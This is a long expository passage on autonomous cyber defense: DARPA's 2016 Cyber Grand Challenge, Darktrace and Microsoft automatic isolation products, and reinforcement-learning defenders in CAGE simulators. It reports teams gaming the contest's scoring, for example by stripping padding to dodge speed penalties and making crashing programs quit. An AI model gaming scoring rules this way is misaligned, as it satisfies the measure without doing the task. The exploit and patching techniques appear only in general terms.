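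More than 100 teams started the competition, according to DARPA's *CGC*, a summary of the program. Seven reached the final, held in a Las Vegas ballroom on August 4, 2016. First place won $2 million, second $1 million and third $750,000. DARPA cut the teams' machines off from all outside networks, and nobody could touch them until the contest was over. The final ran for 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

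In the qualifying round, in June 2015, each system had 24 hours to find and patch flaws in 131 programs. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system found flaws in 65 of them and rewrote 94, but came ninth and missed the final. Shellphish, a group of hackers based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, crashed only 42 programs and protected 49, but qualified. *Mechanical Phish* (2018), by group members Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, partly credits the speed of the group's patched programs. It adds that one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches performed badly.

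### Services, attacks and a simplified operating system

In the final, all seven machines ran the same network services, which were small programs with deliberately planted flaws. They usually ran 15 services at once, and 82 over the whole day. Some services reproduced famous flaws, including the one Slammer used. Each machine had to keep its own copies running, patch them, and attack the copies on the other six machines.

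The machines submitted their patches and attacks to DARPA's referee system, which installed the patches and ran the attacks. An attack succeeded if it either crashed the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) or read four bytes of secret data. The first stood for taking control of the program, and the second for theft. Rivals could download every patched program and look for flaws that the patch had missed.

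The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. Programs use system calls to have the operating system do things such as send data or reserve memory. Linux has more than 300 system calls, but DECREE had seven. Many analysis tools have to model the effect of every call, so DECREE saved the teams much tedious work. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* points out that DECREE was also a safety measure, because attack software that escaped would have been useless against ordinary computers.

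*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) argues that DECREE was the main thing that made the contest possible with the technology of the time. DECREE also limits what the result shows. DECREE programs could not store files, so no patch could corrupt a customer's data. After the contest, Shellphish's machine could analyze and patch Linux programs only if they used very few system calls.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

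Mayhem, the eventual winner, came from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. When Mayhem received a new service, it first looked for inputs that would crash the program, using two main methods.

Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs. When an altered input makes the program run code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Fuzzing is fast and works on large programs, but it is bad at getting past checks that very few inputs satisfy. Suppose a service reads a 32-bit number x and continues only if 3x + 7 = 3,000,007. A fuzzer that picks x at random has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing the check on each try.

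Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It follows the program to the check, builds a formula for the condition and solves it, which here gives x = 1,000,000. This is much slower, and the number of paths can double at every yes-or-no decision, so there may be more than a billion after 30 decisions.

*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by ForAllSecure's chief executive, reported that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. These figures understate the value of symbolic execution, because it often solved the check blocking a promising part of the program, where the fuzzer then found the bug.

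The system then had to turn a crash into an attack. A crash shows that a program has a bug, but not that an attacker can control what happens. The system had to work out which input bytes ended up in the registers, then choose bytes that put the agreed values there. Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, did this by changing one byte at a time and watching the registers, or by tracing the crash symbolically and solving for the input. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 services but produced only 15 attacks, partly because of bugs in its own code.

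Mayhem wrote two kinds of patch. One added general safety checks throughout the program, making many flaws harder to exploit even if they hadn't been found. The other added checks to the code where Mayhem had found a particular bug. Mayhem then replayed test inputs on the patched program to check whether it still behaved the same way and ran at the same speed.

DARPA wanted patches that corrected individual flaws, and it penalized slow programs partly to discourage general hardening. Shellphish used only general hardening in the final because it had not finished its targeted patches. The organizers had padded each small program with a PDF file and a pointless calculation on it, so that a minor change would not count as a large percentage change. Teams got around the penalty by removing this padding, which made room for their safety checks. In the qualifying round, where a crash counted as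 a successful attack, at least one team replaced the crashing instruction with one that made the program quit.

Finally, Mayhem had to decide whether to install a patch at all. Brumley wrote that if a patch slowed the service by 5%, it could be better to keep the original with its bug unless someone seemed to be attacking it.

### How a correct patch could lower the score

The organizers Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they scored each service in each round. With a factor of 100 that DARPA applied on the day, the formula was

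score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. DARPA put the program through test cases and took the lower of two results, one for how many it passed and one for how much time and memory it used. The first 5% of extra time or memory was free.
- Security was 2 if no rival attacked the service successfully in that round, and 1 otherwise.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copy the machine attacked successfully.

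Installing a patch set a service's availability score to 0 for one round, which simulated downtime, and gave rivals a chance to study the patch. A machine could earn at most 400 points from one service in one round. A machine that did nothing earned 200, or 100 if a rival broke in. DARPA kept the exact penalty for slow programs secret so that teams could not exploit it, but this made it hard for teams to program their machines to make sensible decisions about patching.

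Suppose that a service has ten rounds left, and ignore the points for attacking rivals:

| | No successful attacks | A successful attack every round if unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 10 × 200 = 2,000 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Perfect patch | 9 × 200 = 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch that costs 5% of availability | 9 × 190 = 1,710 | 1,710 |

Even a perfect patch loses 200 points if nobody attacks. In the earlier threshold, C/(C + S), the harm from an unnecessary patch (C) is therefore 200 and the benefit of a necessary one (S) is 800, so the machine should install the perfect patch if the chance of an attack is above 20%. For the slower patch, C is 290 and S is 710, which raises the threshold to 29%. In the final, machines successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 services, or 24%. With these figures, patching every service is a good policy if the patches are perfect, but not if they reduce availability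 by 5%.

### Results of the final

The points below are the official totals. Team Shellphish counted the attacks from the contest's data.

| Machine | Team | Points | Successful attacks on rivals | Own services that rivals broke into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 214 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 402 | 12 |
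| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 22 | 18 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 210 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish made 18 times as many successful attacks as Jima and lost fewer services, but scored only 3% more. Most of the points came from keeping services running. The order below first place is somewhat arbitrary, because DARPA's measurements varied. In the first round of each service, before anyone could have patched it, Mechanical Phish's average availability was 0.982 and Jima's was 0.999, although they were running identical programs. Team Shellphish calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest machines' measurements could change the scores by more than the gap between second and third place.

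Mayhem won although it did almost nothing in the second half. It made nearly all of its successful attacks in the first 49 rounds. Its builders noticed that it had stopped sending any traffic and asked to restart it. DARPA paused the game, found no fault in its own equipment and refused. Vamosi reports in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that Mike Walker, who ran the program, explained that full autonomy sometimes means that autonomous systems fail.

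The team never established the cause. Data seems to have arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so Mayhem submitted answers for rounds that had already ended, and the referee rejected them. The team had never run Mayhem for that long. DARPA's practice sessions lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, which was too short to reveal a problem that builds up over hours.

The analysis *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) uses DARPA's public data to list every machine's score in every round and estimate what a machine that did nothing would have earned. In the first 50 rounds, Mayhem scored 145,014, nearly 12,000 more than the estimate for doing nothing. In the other 46, while stalled, it scored 125,028, about 300 less than the estimate. Xandra alone outscored it in those 46 rounds, by only about 1,500 points.

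fuzyll estimated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points over the whole contest and come third, winning $750,000. Team Shellphish used a stricter method, which counted a service as broken into for all later rounds once any attack on it had succeeded. This gave 255,678 points, still enough for third place.

Both estimates could be somewhat high, because a few attacks that would have worked on an unpatched service may have failed against every patched copy and so not shown up in the scores. Team Shellphish thought this was uncommon, since Mayhem patched only 10 services and would have remained an easy target. The estimates also depend on how weak the attackers were. If rivals had broken into every service in every round, a machine that did nothing would have scored 142,200 and come last by a wide margin.

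### When the machines patched

ForAllSecure expected that many services would never be successfully attacked, so it had Mayhem look for signs of danger before patching. The team's captain, Alex Rebert, told Vamosi that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, rivals would probably find it too, so it was worth patching. ForAllSecure also used Mayhem to try to trick rivals into patching needlessly. If Mayhem could crash a service but not take control of it, it sent the crashing input anyway, so that the other machine might treat it as a real attack.

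Xandra was the most balanced machine. According to Nguyen-Tuong and Davidson's *Xandra* (2018), it ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in proving flaws in rivals' services. Rivals broke into more of Xandra's services than Mechanical Phish's, but for fewer rounds in total. Team Shellphish guessed that Xandra could detect attacks and that it patched its services only when it detected one.

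Mechanical Phish patched nearly everything, because Shellphish had assumed that attacks would succeed against about 70% of services. Afterwards, the team recalculated its score under other policies:

| Policy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly every service (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
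| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |

The team blamed its mistake on the low number of successful attacks, but the quality of its patches mattered at least as much. Fuzyll's figures imply that attacks succeeded against at least one machine in 259 of the 1,422 cases in which a service was in play for a round. A machine that did nothing would have lost 25,900 points to these attacks. Patching each of the 82 services once would have lost it 16,400 points to downtime. If the patches were early and faultless, this could therefore have beaten doing nothing by up to 9,500 points.

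Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services but had to withdraw 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. Fewer than 2% of its patches had failed in either way in tests on the qualifying programs, so the team had decided not to test them thoroughly during the contest. A timing bug also made the system submit some patches more than once. It made 107 submissions and lost about 17,000 points from the resulting downtime alone.

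In one case Mechanical Phish reacted to a false signal, much as the health checks did in the cloud outages. In round 39 it patched one service, and then the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The services shared a server, so DARPA's measurements of one could affect the others. Mechanical Phish treated all of its patches as faulty and withdrew them, which caused more downtime and exposed the services to attack again. In the next three rounds it scored nearly 5,000 points less than a machine that did nothing would have.

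Price and colleagues think the best policy was to patch a service only after an attack on it had succeeded. This required the machine to recognize the attack, which Team Shellphish found very hard. A crash report did not show whether a rival had taken control, and replaying the recorded traffic often failed because the services behaved in complicated ways. A machine could avoid this problem by patching a service after its own attack on it succeeded. That success showed that the flaw was real, and rivals might copy the attack from the traffic.

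Price and colleagues describe one unnamed team that waited for signs of a break-in, but whose machine then kept patches that had made a service completely unavailable. The team had removed, at the last minute, the code for responding to such failures.

Some teams put traps in their patches. One team added a flaw that looked easy to exploit but could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Mechanical Phish's patches contained code that made a common analysis tool hang, and this broke part of the live display for the audience. Another team's attacks left the victim's program in an endless loop, which used up processor time and could slow other services on the same server.

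### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the Capture the Flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, where some of the world's best human teams attack and defend services much as the machines had in the final. According to *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a summary of DARPA's competition, the organizers had adapted their contest to DARPA's format so that a machine could take part. When DARPA (2016) announced the audited results, Walker said it would be shocking if Mayhem finished anywhere but last.

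Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555. According to Brumley, who co-created Mayhem and was the Plaid Parliament's faculty mentor, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. He also said that the Plaid Parliament at one point suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, and that Mayhem did so because it could track an extremely complicated series of program states. Brumley's roles made him well placed to know this, but he also had a product to promote.

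The small gap in score between Mayhem and the human team in 14th place is weak evidence that Mayhem was nearly as good. In DARPA's final, a machine that did nothing would have earned 96% of the winner's score. The contest against human teams used a similar format, which may also have narrowed the gaps between teams' scores.

### From the contest to real networks

On the day of the final, Walker said it had provided "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible", according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which didn't go very far. His claim is right in a narrow sense. The machines found flaws in programs they had never seen, and wrote working attacks and patches for some of them within minutes, without human help. Price and colleagues also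 found no case in which a rival exploited a flaw that a patch had accidentally introduced.

Downtime mattered more in the contest than on a real network, and successful attacks mattered less, so the good score for doing nothing is not a reason to leave real servers unpatched. An average service was in play for about 17 rounds, or 100 minutes, so one round of downtime took up 6% of its life. A web server runs for years, so restarting it for a patch takes up a far smaller share. A successful attack in the contest only halved the points for one service in one round, while a real intruder can steal a customer database or use the server to reach other machines.

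The contest also made patching look safer than it is. DARPA had thousands of test cases for each service and told each machine within a round or two whether a patch had broken anything. These reports allowed Mechanical Phish to withdraw its 17 bad patches. Most real programs have no such complete set of tests, and their users do things that nobody has thought to test. The medical facility whose records program Sophos disabled in 2012 learned about the fault when the program crashed in front of staff.

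Real programs are also much larger and depend on files, databases and hundreds of system calls. *SoK* (2026) describes how DARPA addressed this in its later AI Cyber Challenge by using real open-source software. Every program in the 2016 contest contained a planted flaw, so the machines never had to decide whether a program needed fixing.

The final provided little evidence that such systems can run unattended for long, since the best one stalled about halfway through a nine-hour day. One of Mayhem's builders told Vamosi that in ordinary use the team would have introduced the system slowly, tested it on real traffic, and fixed the fault. That is a fair defense of Mayhem as a product, but it assumes that people are watching the system. Two years after the contest, Brumley said in ForAllSecure's *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley* that the company was trying to sell some, but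 not all, of the technology it had demonstrated. He expected a self-defending computer system to reach the market in 10 to 15 years.

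## Products that isolate computers and accounts, 2016 to 2026

While DARPA's contestants were building machines that could rewrite programs, security companies began to sell software that cuts a suspect computer or account off from the network and leaves the repairs to people. Two well-known examples are Autonomous Response, formerly called Antigena, from the British company Darktrace, and automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft added to its Defender security software for large customers in November 2022.

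Real attacks are rare, and the two products handle this differently. Darktrace mostly lowers the threshold for acting, C/(C + S), by starting with small actions that do little harm if they are mistaken. Microsoft mostly raises the chance that the alarm is genuine by waiting for several signs of the same attack.

### Darktrace: blocking unusual behavior

Darktrace's software watches an organization's traffic, learns each device's "pattern of life", such as which machines it normally contacts, and looks for departures from it. Because the software needs no signature, it can react to an attack that nobody has seen before. But people also do unusual things for good reasons, such as starting work with a new supplier, installing a new program, or migrating a server, as the staff do in one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios.

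Darktrace therefore offers responses of increasing severity:

1. Block one kind of connection, such as file transfers from the device to outside machines.
2. Allow the device to do only what is normal for it, or for a group of similar devices.
3. Block all of the device's outgoing or incoming traffic.
4. Quarantine the device completely.

The second response is the most distinctive. If it restricts an employee's device by mistake, her usual programs keep working and only new activity fails. Twycross and Williamson's throttle spared ordinary users in much the same way, by delaying only connections to new machines. The restriction does the most harm when people have to do something unusual, such as switching to a backup system during an outage. It also does little against an intruder who uses only the device's normal connections.

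### Microsoft: waiting for several signs

Microsoft's software combines alerts about e-mail, logins, devices and online applications into a single incident, works out which computers and accounts the attacker controls, and cuts them off. *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) gives an example in which a user clicks a link in an e-mail, the user's computer connects to an address, and someone signs in to the user's account from that same address. Each event is common, but together they suggest that the link led to a fake login page whose owner has already used the stolen login, since a genuine sign-in would come from the user's own address. Because the three signs come from different products, a harmless event that triggers one is less likely to trigger the others.

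The software can then respond in several ways:

| Response | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Every other computer with Defender refuses to communicate with the suspect one | Does little for a laptop in a café, away from those computers |
| Isolate a device | Defender on the suspect computer blocks nearly all its traffic, except to Microsoft's security service | Works only on office workstations and laptops that run Defender |
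| Contain a user | Computers with Defender refuse the account's remote logins and file access | The account still works elsewhere |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account in the organization's directory | Stops all the person's work that needs the account |

Microsoft released the newest of these responses, isolation, as a preview in May 2026. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a post on an anonymous practitioner's blog, explains how it differs from containment. Containing a user is the narrowest response. It blocks the few protocols that intruders use to move between machines, ends open remote desktop sessions and lets legitimate traffic through, according to Appel's *Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft 365 XDR*.

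Microsoft's software restricts some servers less than it restricts workstations. These include domain controllers, which check everyone's logins. Microsoft points out that responders cannot turn these off without risking the whole business, so the software blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves the server's essential functions running. Microsoft evidently assumes that as a machine becomes more important, the harm from disconnecting it fully grows faster than the benefit.

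Microsoft defines confidence in a detector as the detector's precision, and reports keeping this at 99% or higher for containment, based on data from real networks. It runs new detectors in audit mode first, then releases them in stages. These precautions would have limited several of the antivirus outages. At 99% precision, acting is worthwhile unless a mistake does more than 99 times as much harm as a correct action prevents.

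The figure is an average over many customers, and precision falls where attacks are rarer. Suppose the software makes 99 correct interventions for every wrong one at a typical company. At a company with the same amount of harmless activity but a tenth as many attacks, it would make only 9.9 correct interventions for every wrong one, a precision of 91%.

Microsoft also decides which interventions were correct. It relies partly on human experts and partly on machine learning and signal correlation, which are the same kinds of evidence that trigger the interventions. Precision also does not measure how many attacks the software misses, so a detector that acted only on the most blatant attacks could reach 99% precision and still let most intruders through.

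### One ransomware attack under both designs

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer that had set the software to ask for approval before each action. Nobody approved any, so the attack ran to completion while the software recorded the actions it would have taken. The last column below is an estimate based on Microsoft's descriptions of its own product, which is not part of Heinemeyer's account.

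| Stage | What happened | What Darktrace's software proposed | What Microsoft's would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | A device fetched a program from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted | Block connections to that server | Nothing yet, unless Defender recognized the program |
| Contact with the attacker | The device contacted the server again, then others with certificates that no trusted authority had checked | Block all the device's outgoing traffic | Perhaps isolate the device, if other signs pointed to malware |
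| Search for targets | The device made over 160,000 failed connections to ports for remote desktop and file sharing | A more severe block | Contain or isolate the device, if it could link the scan to the earlier signs |
| Spread | After several quiet days, the device reached 38 others with a remote administration tool and put a malicious file on 28 | Limit the device to its normal behavior, then block all its outgoing traffic | Contain the device and the account that the attacker was using |
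| Encryption | At least 40 devices showed signs of encrypting files | Quarantine those devices | Contain the devices and disable the account |

The two products differ mainly in how early they act. Darktrace's software would act on one odd download because blocking a single server disrupts little. Microsoft's would probably have waited, which might have given the attacker time to get established but would have been less likely to interrupt an employee who was downloading something harmless. By the time the ransomware was spreading, both would have taken strong action. D365Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender* reproduces a Microsoft text in which the response to a similar attack is to contain the computer that is spreading the ransomware and disable the compromised account.

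The case is better evidence against leaving alerts unread than for responding in seconds. Heinemeyer uses it to argue for letting the software act alone, and it supports that argument in one respect, because the software needed the customer's approval and in practice nothing was done. But the attack lasted five days, and the first device was quiet for four of them, so someone who read the alerts once a day could have stopped it. Speed mattered mainly during the spread, when the software proposed its first block at 8:03 and a stricter one at 8:43.

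Heinemeyer's claim that an automatic block would have ended the attack at the first download is also impossible to check, because the attacker could have tried another server. He also does not say how many harmless downloads the software would have blocked on the same network that week.

### What the companies report stopping

Microsoft's most detailed case comes from QNET, a direct-selling company, where an employee opened a malicious file in 2026. According to Microsoft, two of Defender's detection systems flagged a suspicious command at 9:23:20. Defender selected the computer for isolation at 9:25:02 and finished isolating it at 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the command was flagged. Defender detected no further malicious activity, and the computer was already isolated when QNET's analyst took over.

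Those 128 seconds start at the detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the employee opened the file and the computer contacted the attacker's server between 8:30 and 9:22, although the same post elsewhere gives the opening time as about 9:23. If the timeline is right, the attacker had between one and 53 minutes before the software detected anything. Microsoft does not identify the program the attacker was trying to install, which might have been ransomware or something much less serious, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the isolation prevented.

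There is even less evidence for the two earlier cases. According to trackr.live, Microsoft reported in October 2023 that it had blocked an Akira ransomware attack about 30 minutes after it began, and had stopped an intruder at 4 a.m. from spreading further through a medical research laboratory's network.

Darktrace reports that at an unnamed city in the western United States, its software responded on its own to 58% of incidents and saved 4,316 hours of work, roughly what two full-time employees do in a year. The company doesn't define an incident or say how many there were. If harmless anomalies count as incidents, every unnecessary block adds to both figures.

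All of these accounts come from the sellers, including the praise from QNET, which Microsoft published. None gives the number of wrong actions. According to the trackr.live post, as of May 2026 Microsoft had not published an overall false-positive rate or how much sooner, on average, its software ends an intrusion. The post treats the 99% as a design target and the cases as anecdotes consistent with it, which seems a fair reading.

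### Who lets the software act alone

Adoption figures are just as hard to interpret. Darktrace states that 85% of its customers deploy detection and autonomous response "in parallel", but this doesn't show how many let the software act without approval. The ransomware victim of 2019 had also deployed both, and its software needed approval to act. Darktrace says that many customers start in the approval mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks, but it gives no number. In *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, Darktrace's survey of security professionals, 45% named the use of automation to find flaws and combine exploits as one of their biggest concerns, but worry about AI attacks is a poor measure of willingness to let software disconnect machines.

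Some organizations that use Microsoft Defender may allow unapproved action without having decided to. Administrators can set how much Defender does by itself on each group of devices. According to Microsoft's settings guide, attack disruption runs without approval even at the level called "semi", although the name suggests that a person has to agree. To prevent this, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages. The new isolation feature is also on by default for customers who already use attack disruption and meet its requirements, according to trackr.live. A survey of how many organizations had switched on automatic isolation would therefore miss those that had merely left it on.

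Some organizations keep human approval, understandably, because a wrong disconnection brings complaints at once, whereas staff may never learn which attack a correct one prevented. *One does not simply defend agentically*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a broader explanation, quoting the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A defender who wants to disconnect the payroll server, for example, needs the consent of the people who run payroll. The trackr.live author similarly expects that agreeing on which machines the software may never isolate will be harder than configuring it.

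Trust can also grow with use. Darktrace quotes an official of the New Jersey State Bar Association as saying that it took a while to win over the official's team and that the association should have started sooner. Darktrace presumably does not publish quotations from customers who switched the feature off.

### Safeguards and their weak points

Darktrace's customers can let the software act without human approval only at certain times, on certain devices or after certain events. A company could require approval during office hours, when an analyst will answer within minutes, and allow automatic action at night, when waiting does more damage.

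Exclusion lists exempt machines that an organization cannot do without, even briefly. Microsoft lets customers exempt accounts, devices and network addresses, but warns that this weakens the protection. An article on trackr.live recommends that business managers approve the list, and suggests a trading-floor workstation or an operating-room tablet as candidates. A second kind of exclusion lets an isolated computer keep certain connections, for example to backup software. These exclusions apply to both manual and automatic isolation, so exceptions that were harmless when an analyst isolated a few machines a year may leave an attacker a way out of machines isolated automatically.

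Automatic isolation also expires after a time. This limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices over a weekend, but it could put an infected computer back on the network before anyone has examined it. If a computer is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. An alarm on Friday evening could therefore cut off a laptop when its owner opens it on Monday morning.

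Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can reverse an action by releasing the contained device or account from the incident page. This may not work for laptops that send all their traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link to the office. After isolation, such a laptop can no longer reach Microsoft's security service, so an order to release it presumably cannot reach the laptop either. McAfee's customers had the same difficulty in 2010. Microsoft offers a script for freeing computers that stop responding, but it works only on certain versions of Windows with recent updates. Mac users see no message about the isolation, so an employee may report a broken network and lead the help desk to investigate the wrong problem.

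Other automation can also undo a correct action. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that, during an attack, such a program could reactivate an account that Defender has just disabled.

### What officials ask for now

CISA's alert of November 30, 2026, warned of attackers who use AI agent frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn to carry out parts of an intrusion. CISA had responded to such intrusions at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the alert, which gives no timings, the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organizations but do not change their methods or the flaws they exploit.

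Greig reports that Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. The FBI gives the same figure for attackers using ARTEX, and the two agencies may be describing some of the same cases. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how often attackers moved that fast.

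Three hours is long enough for a person to act if somebody sees the alert and has the authority to respond. The case for automation is stronger when intrusions go "from foothold to data theft in minutes" (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*) or when there are too many incidents for the available staff. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than last year.

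Under CISA's remedy, designated people would carry out containment steps approved in advance, which would remove one large delay. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, whom Zorz quotes, observed that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. With that decision already made, the designated person would still have to see the alert and act, which may take five minutes on a weekday afternoon and six hours on a Sunday night. The FBI's approach would instead automate basic containment.

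In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos said that the person who gets the alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may first have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Roy Katmor, whose company Orchid Security sells identity software, argued that organizations could not counter automated attacks just by hiring more people, and called for government standards for automated containment. The utility would need a tested list of what it can safely disconnect whether a person or software responds. The list would tell the person on call what to do, and could later serve as the limits for software that acts without calling anyone.

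## Defenders trained by trial and error, 2019 to 2026

Makers of commercial products mostly decide in advance how their software should respond to each warning sign. Researchers have also tried letting software learn its responses through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns to collect more reward. Such a program might find defenses that nobody would have thought of, but it has to make many mistakes first, so it usually trains in a simulator. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of a widely used simulator, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote that they knew of no defender in everyday use that had learned its responses this way.

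### Intrusion response as a learning problem

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe the usual setup. The simulator divides time into steps, and three things happen in each:

1. The defender receives an observation, such as one bit per computer that shows whether a detector has flagged it.
2. It picks an action from a fixed list, for example scanning a computer, blocking it or reinstalling its software.
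3. The simulator calculates a reward, perhaps −2 for a compromised computer and −1 for a reinstallation.

Training adjusts the defender's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to make the expected total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. The total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, damage 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its full value, and damage 1,000 steps ahead for 0.004%. If a step stands for 30 seconds, 1,000 steps is just over eight hours, so a defender trained this way gains almost nothing by preventing damage that an intruder will do tomorrow. Hicks and colleagues point out that some intruders wait for months.

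A network's defender never knows for certain which computers the attacker controls, because the full state of a network is far too large to examine and alerts are unreliable. It therefore has to act on probabilities. The simulator tracks the attacker's location to calculate the reward, and its designers can easily leak this information to the defender by mistake. Hicks and colleagues call such clues "magic" observations because no real monitoring tool could supply them.

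### The CAGE challenges

Much of this research uses the simulated networks of the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation). The organizer is The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defense research. The first challenge began in August 2021, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*, and the fourth ended in May 2024.

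In CAGE 2, held in 2022, entrants defended a factory's network of 13 computers. The attacker started with full control of one office computer, which the defender could never clean, and tried to reach a server that the factory needed to operate. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the reward for each step:

reward = −0.1 × (W − 1) − S − R − 10 × D

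W is the number of workstations and S the number of servers under the attacker's full control. R is 1 if the defender reinstalls a computer, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupts the factory's server. The defender had 145 possible actions, including decoys that wasted the attacker's time. Trying to remove the attacker from a computer carried no penalty, but it failed if the attacker already had full control. Reinstalling the computer worked even then, but carried a one-point penalty.

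Reinstalling a workstation always loses the defender one point, but it saves 0.1 points for each remaining step if the attacker has full control of the machine. If the probability of full control is p and n steps remain, reinstalling is worthwhile when p × 0.1 × n > 1, or p > 10/n. The threshold is 10% with 100 steps left and 33% with 30 left. It is ten times lower for a server. This calculation ignores the chance that the attacker will move on to other machines or come back. The defender isn't given these thresholds, so it has to learn something like them from the rewards.

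A team called Mindrake won CAGE 1, and a Cardiff University team won CAGE 2 with a similar design, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). The organizers wrote two active attackers. One knew the network and headed straight for the important server, while the other took over each part of the network before moving to the next. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that Mindrake trained one policy against each attacker and a third to choose between the two. Kiely and colleagues found that among the 18 CAGE 2 entries, defenders built this way did best in most of the trials.

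Such a defender succeeds partly by recognizing which of two known programs it is facing, but real attackers are not limited to those two. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) cites researchers whose CAGE 2 defenders had trouble when the network's layout or the attacker's strategy changed. *CybORG++* (2024) found bugs in the simulator, including decoys that did not work as intended, and these bugs had probably influenced the defenders' strategies.

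CAGE 4 was more realistic because five defenders shared a larger network with simulated users and false alerts, and some actions took several steps. Rice and colleagues re-ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained policies are public. Over 500 steps, a network with no defense lost 6,593 points on average, while KEEP lost 191 and H-MARL Expert lost 131. These reductions of 97% and 98% do not depend on a low penalty for reinstalling computers. KEEP reinstalled about 77 computers per run at a penalty of one point each, and with a ten-point penalty it would still have lost only about 890 points.

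The defenders' results depend on the attacker. When Rice and colleagues made the attacker take full control sooner and spend more time disrupting services, both defenders' losses rose about sixfold. *Trident* (2026) reports that redesigned attackers worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average. KEEP also wiped about 42 clean computers in each run, because only 45.6% of its reinstallations were on compromised ones.

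Small differences between CAGE 4 scores mean little. The top two entries on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, but KEEP's score has a standard error of about 6.3 points because its policy picks actions partly at random. The simulator also drops, without warning, any order to a defender that is still busy with its previous action. Rice and colleagues discovered this after adding a scripted supervisor that ordered reinstallations regardless of what the defenders were doing. KEEP carried out 61% of the orders and H-MARL Expert 36%, so the researchers at first concluded that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct. Most of the difference disappeared when the supervisor waited until the defenders were free.

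### Two-hour attacks on 37 virtual machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested simulator-trained defenders on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a closed network built for practicing attack and defense. The range's 37 virtual machines ran Windows and Linux and represented an air delivery service's systems for maintenance, spare parts and salaries. Nyberg and colleagues identified comparable earlier tests, all with fewer than ten machines.

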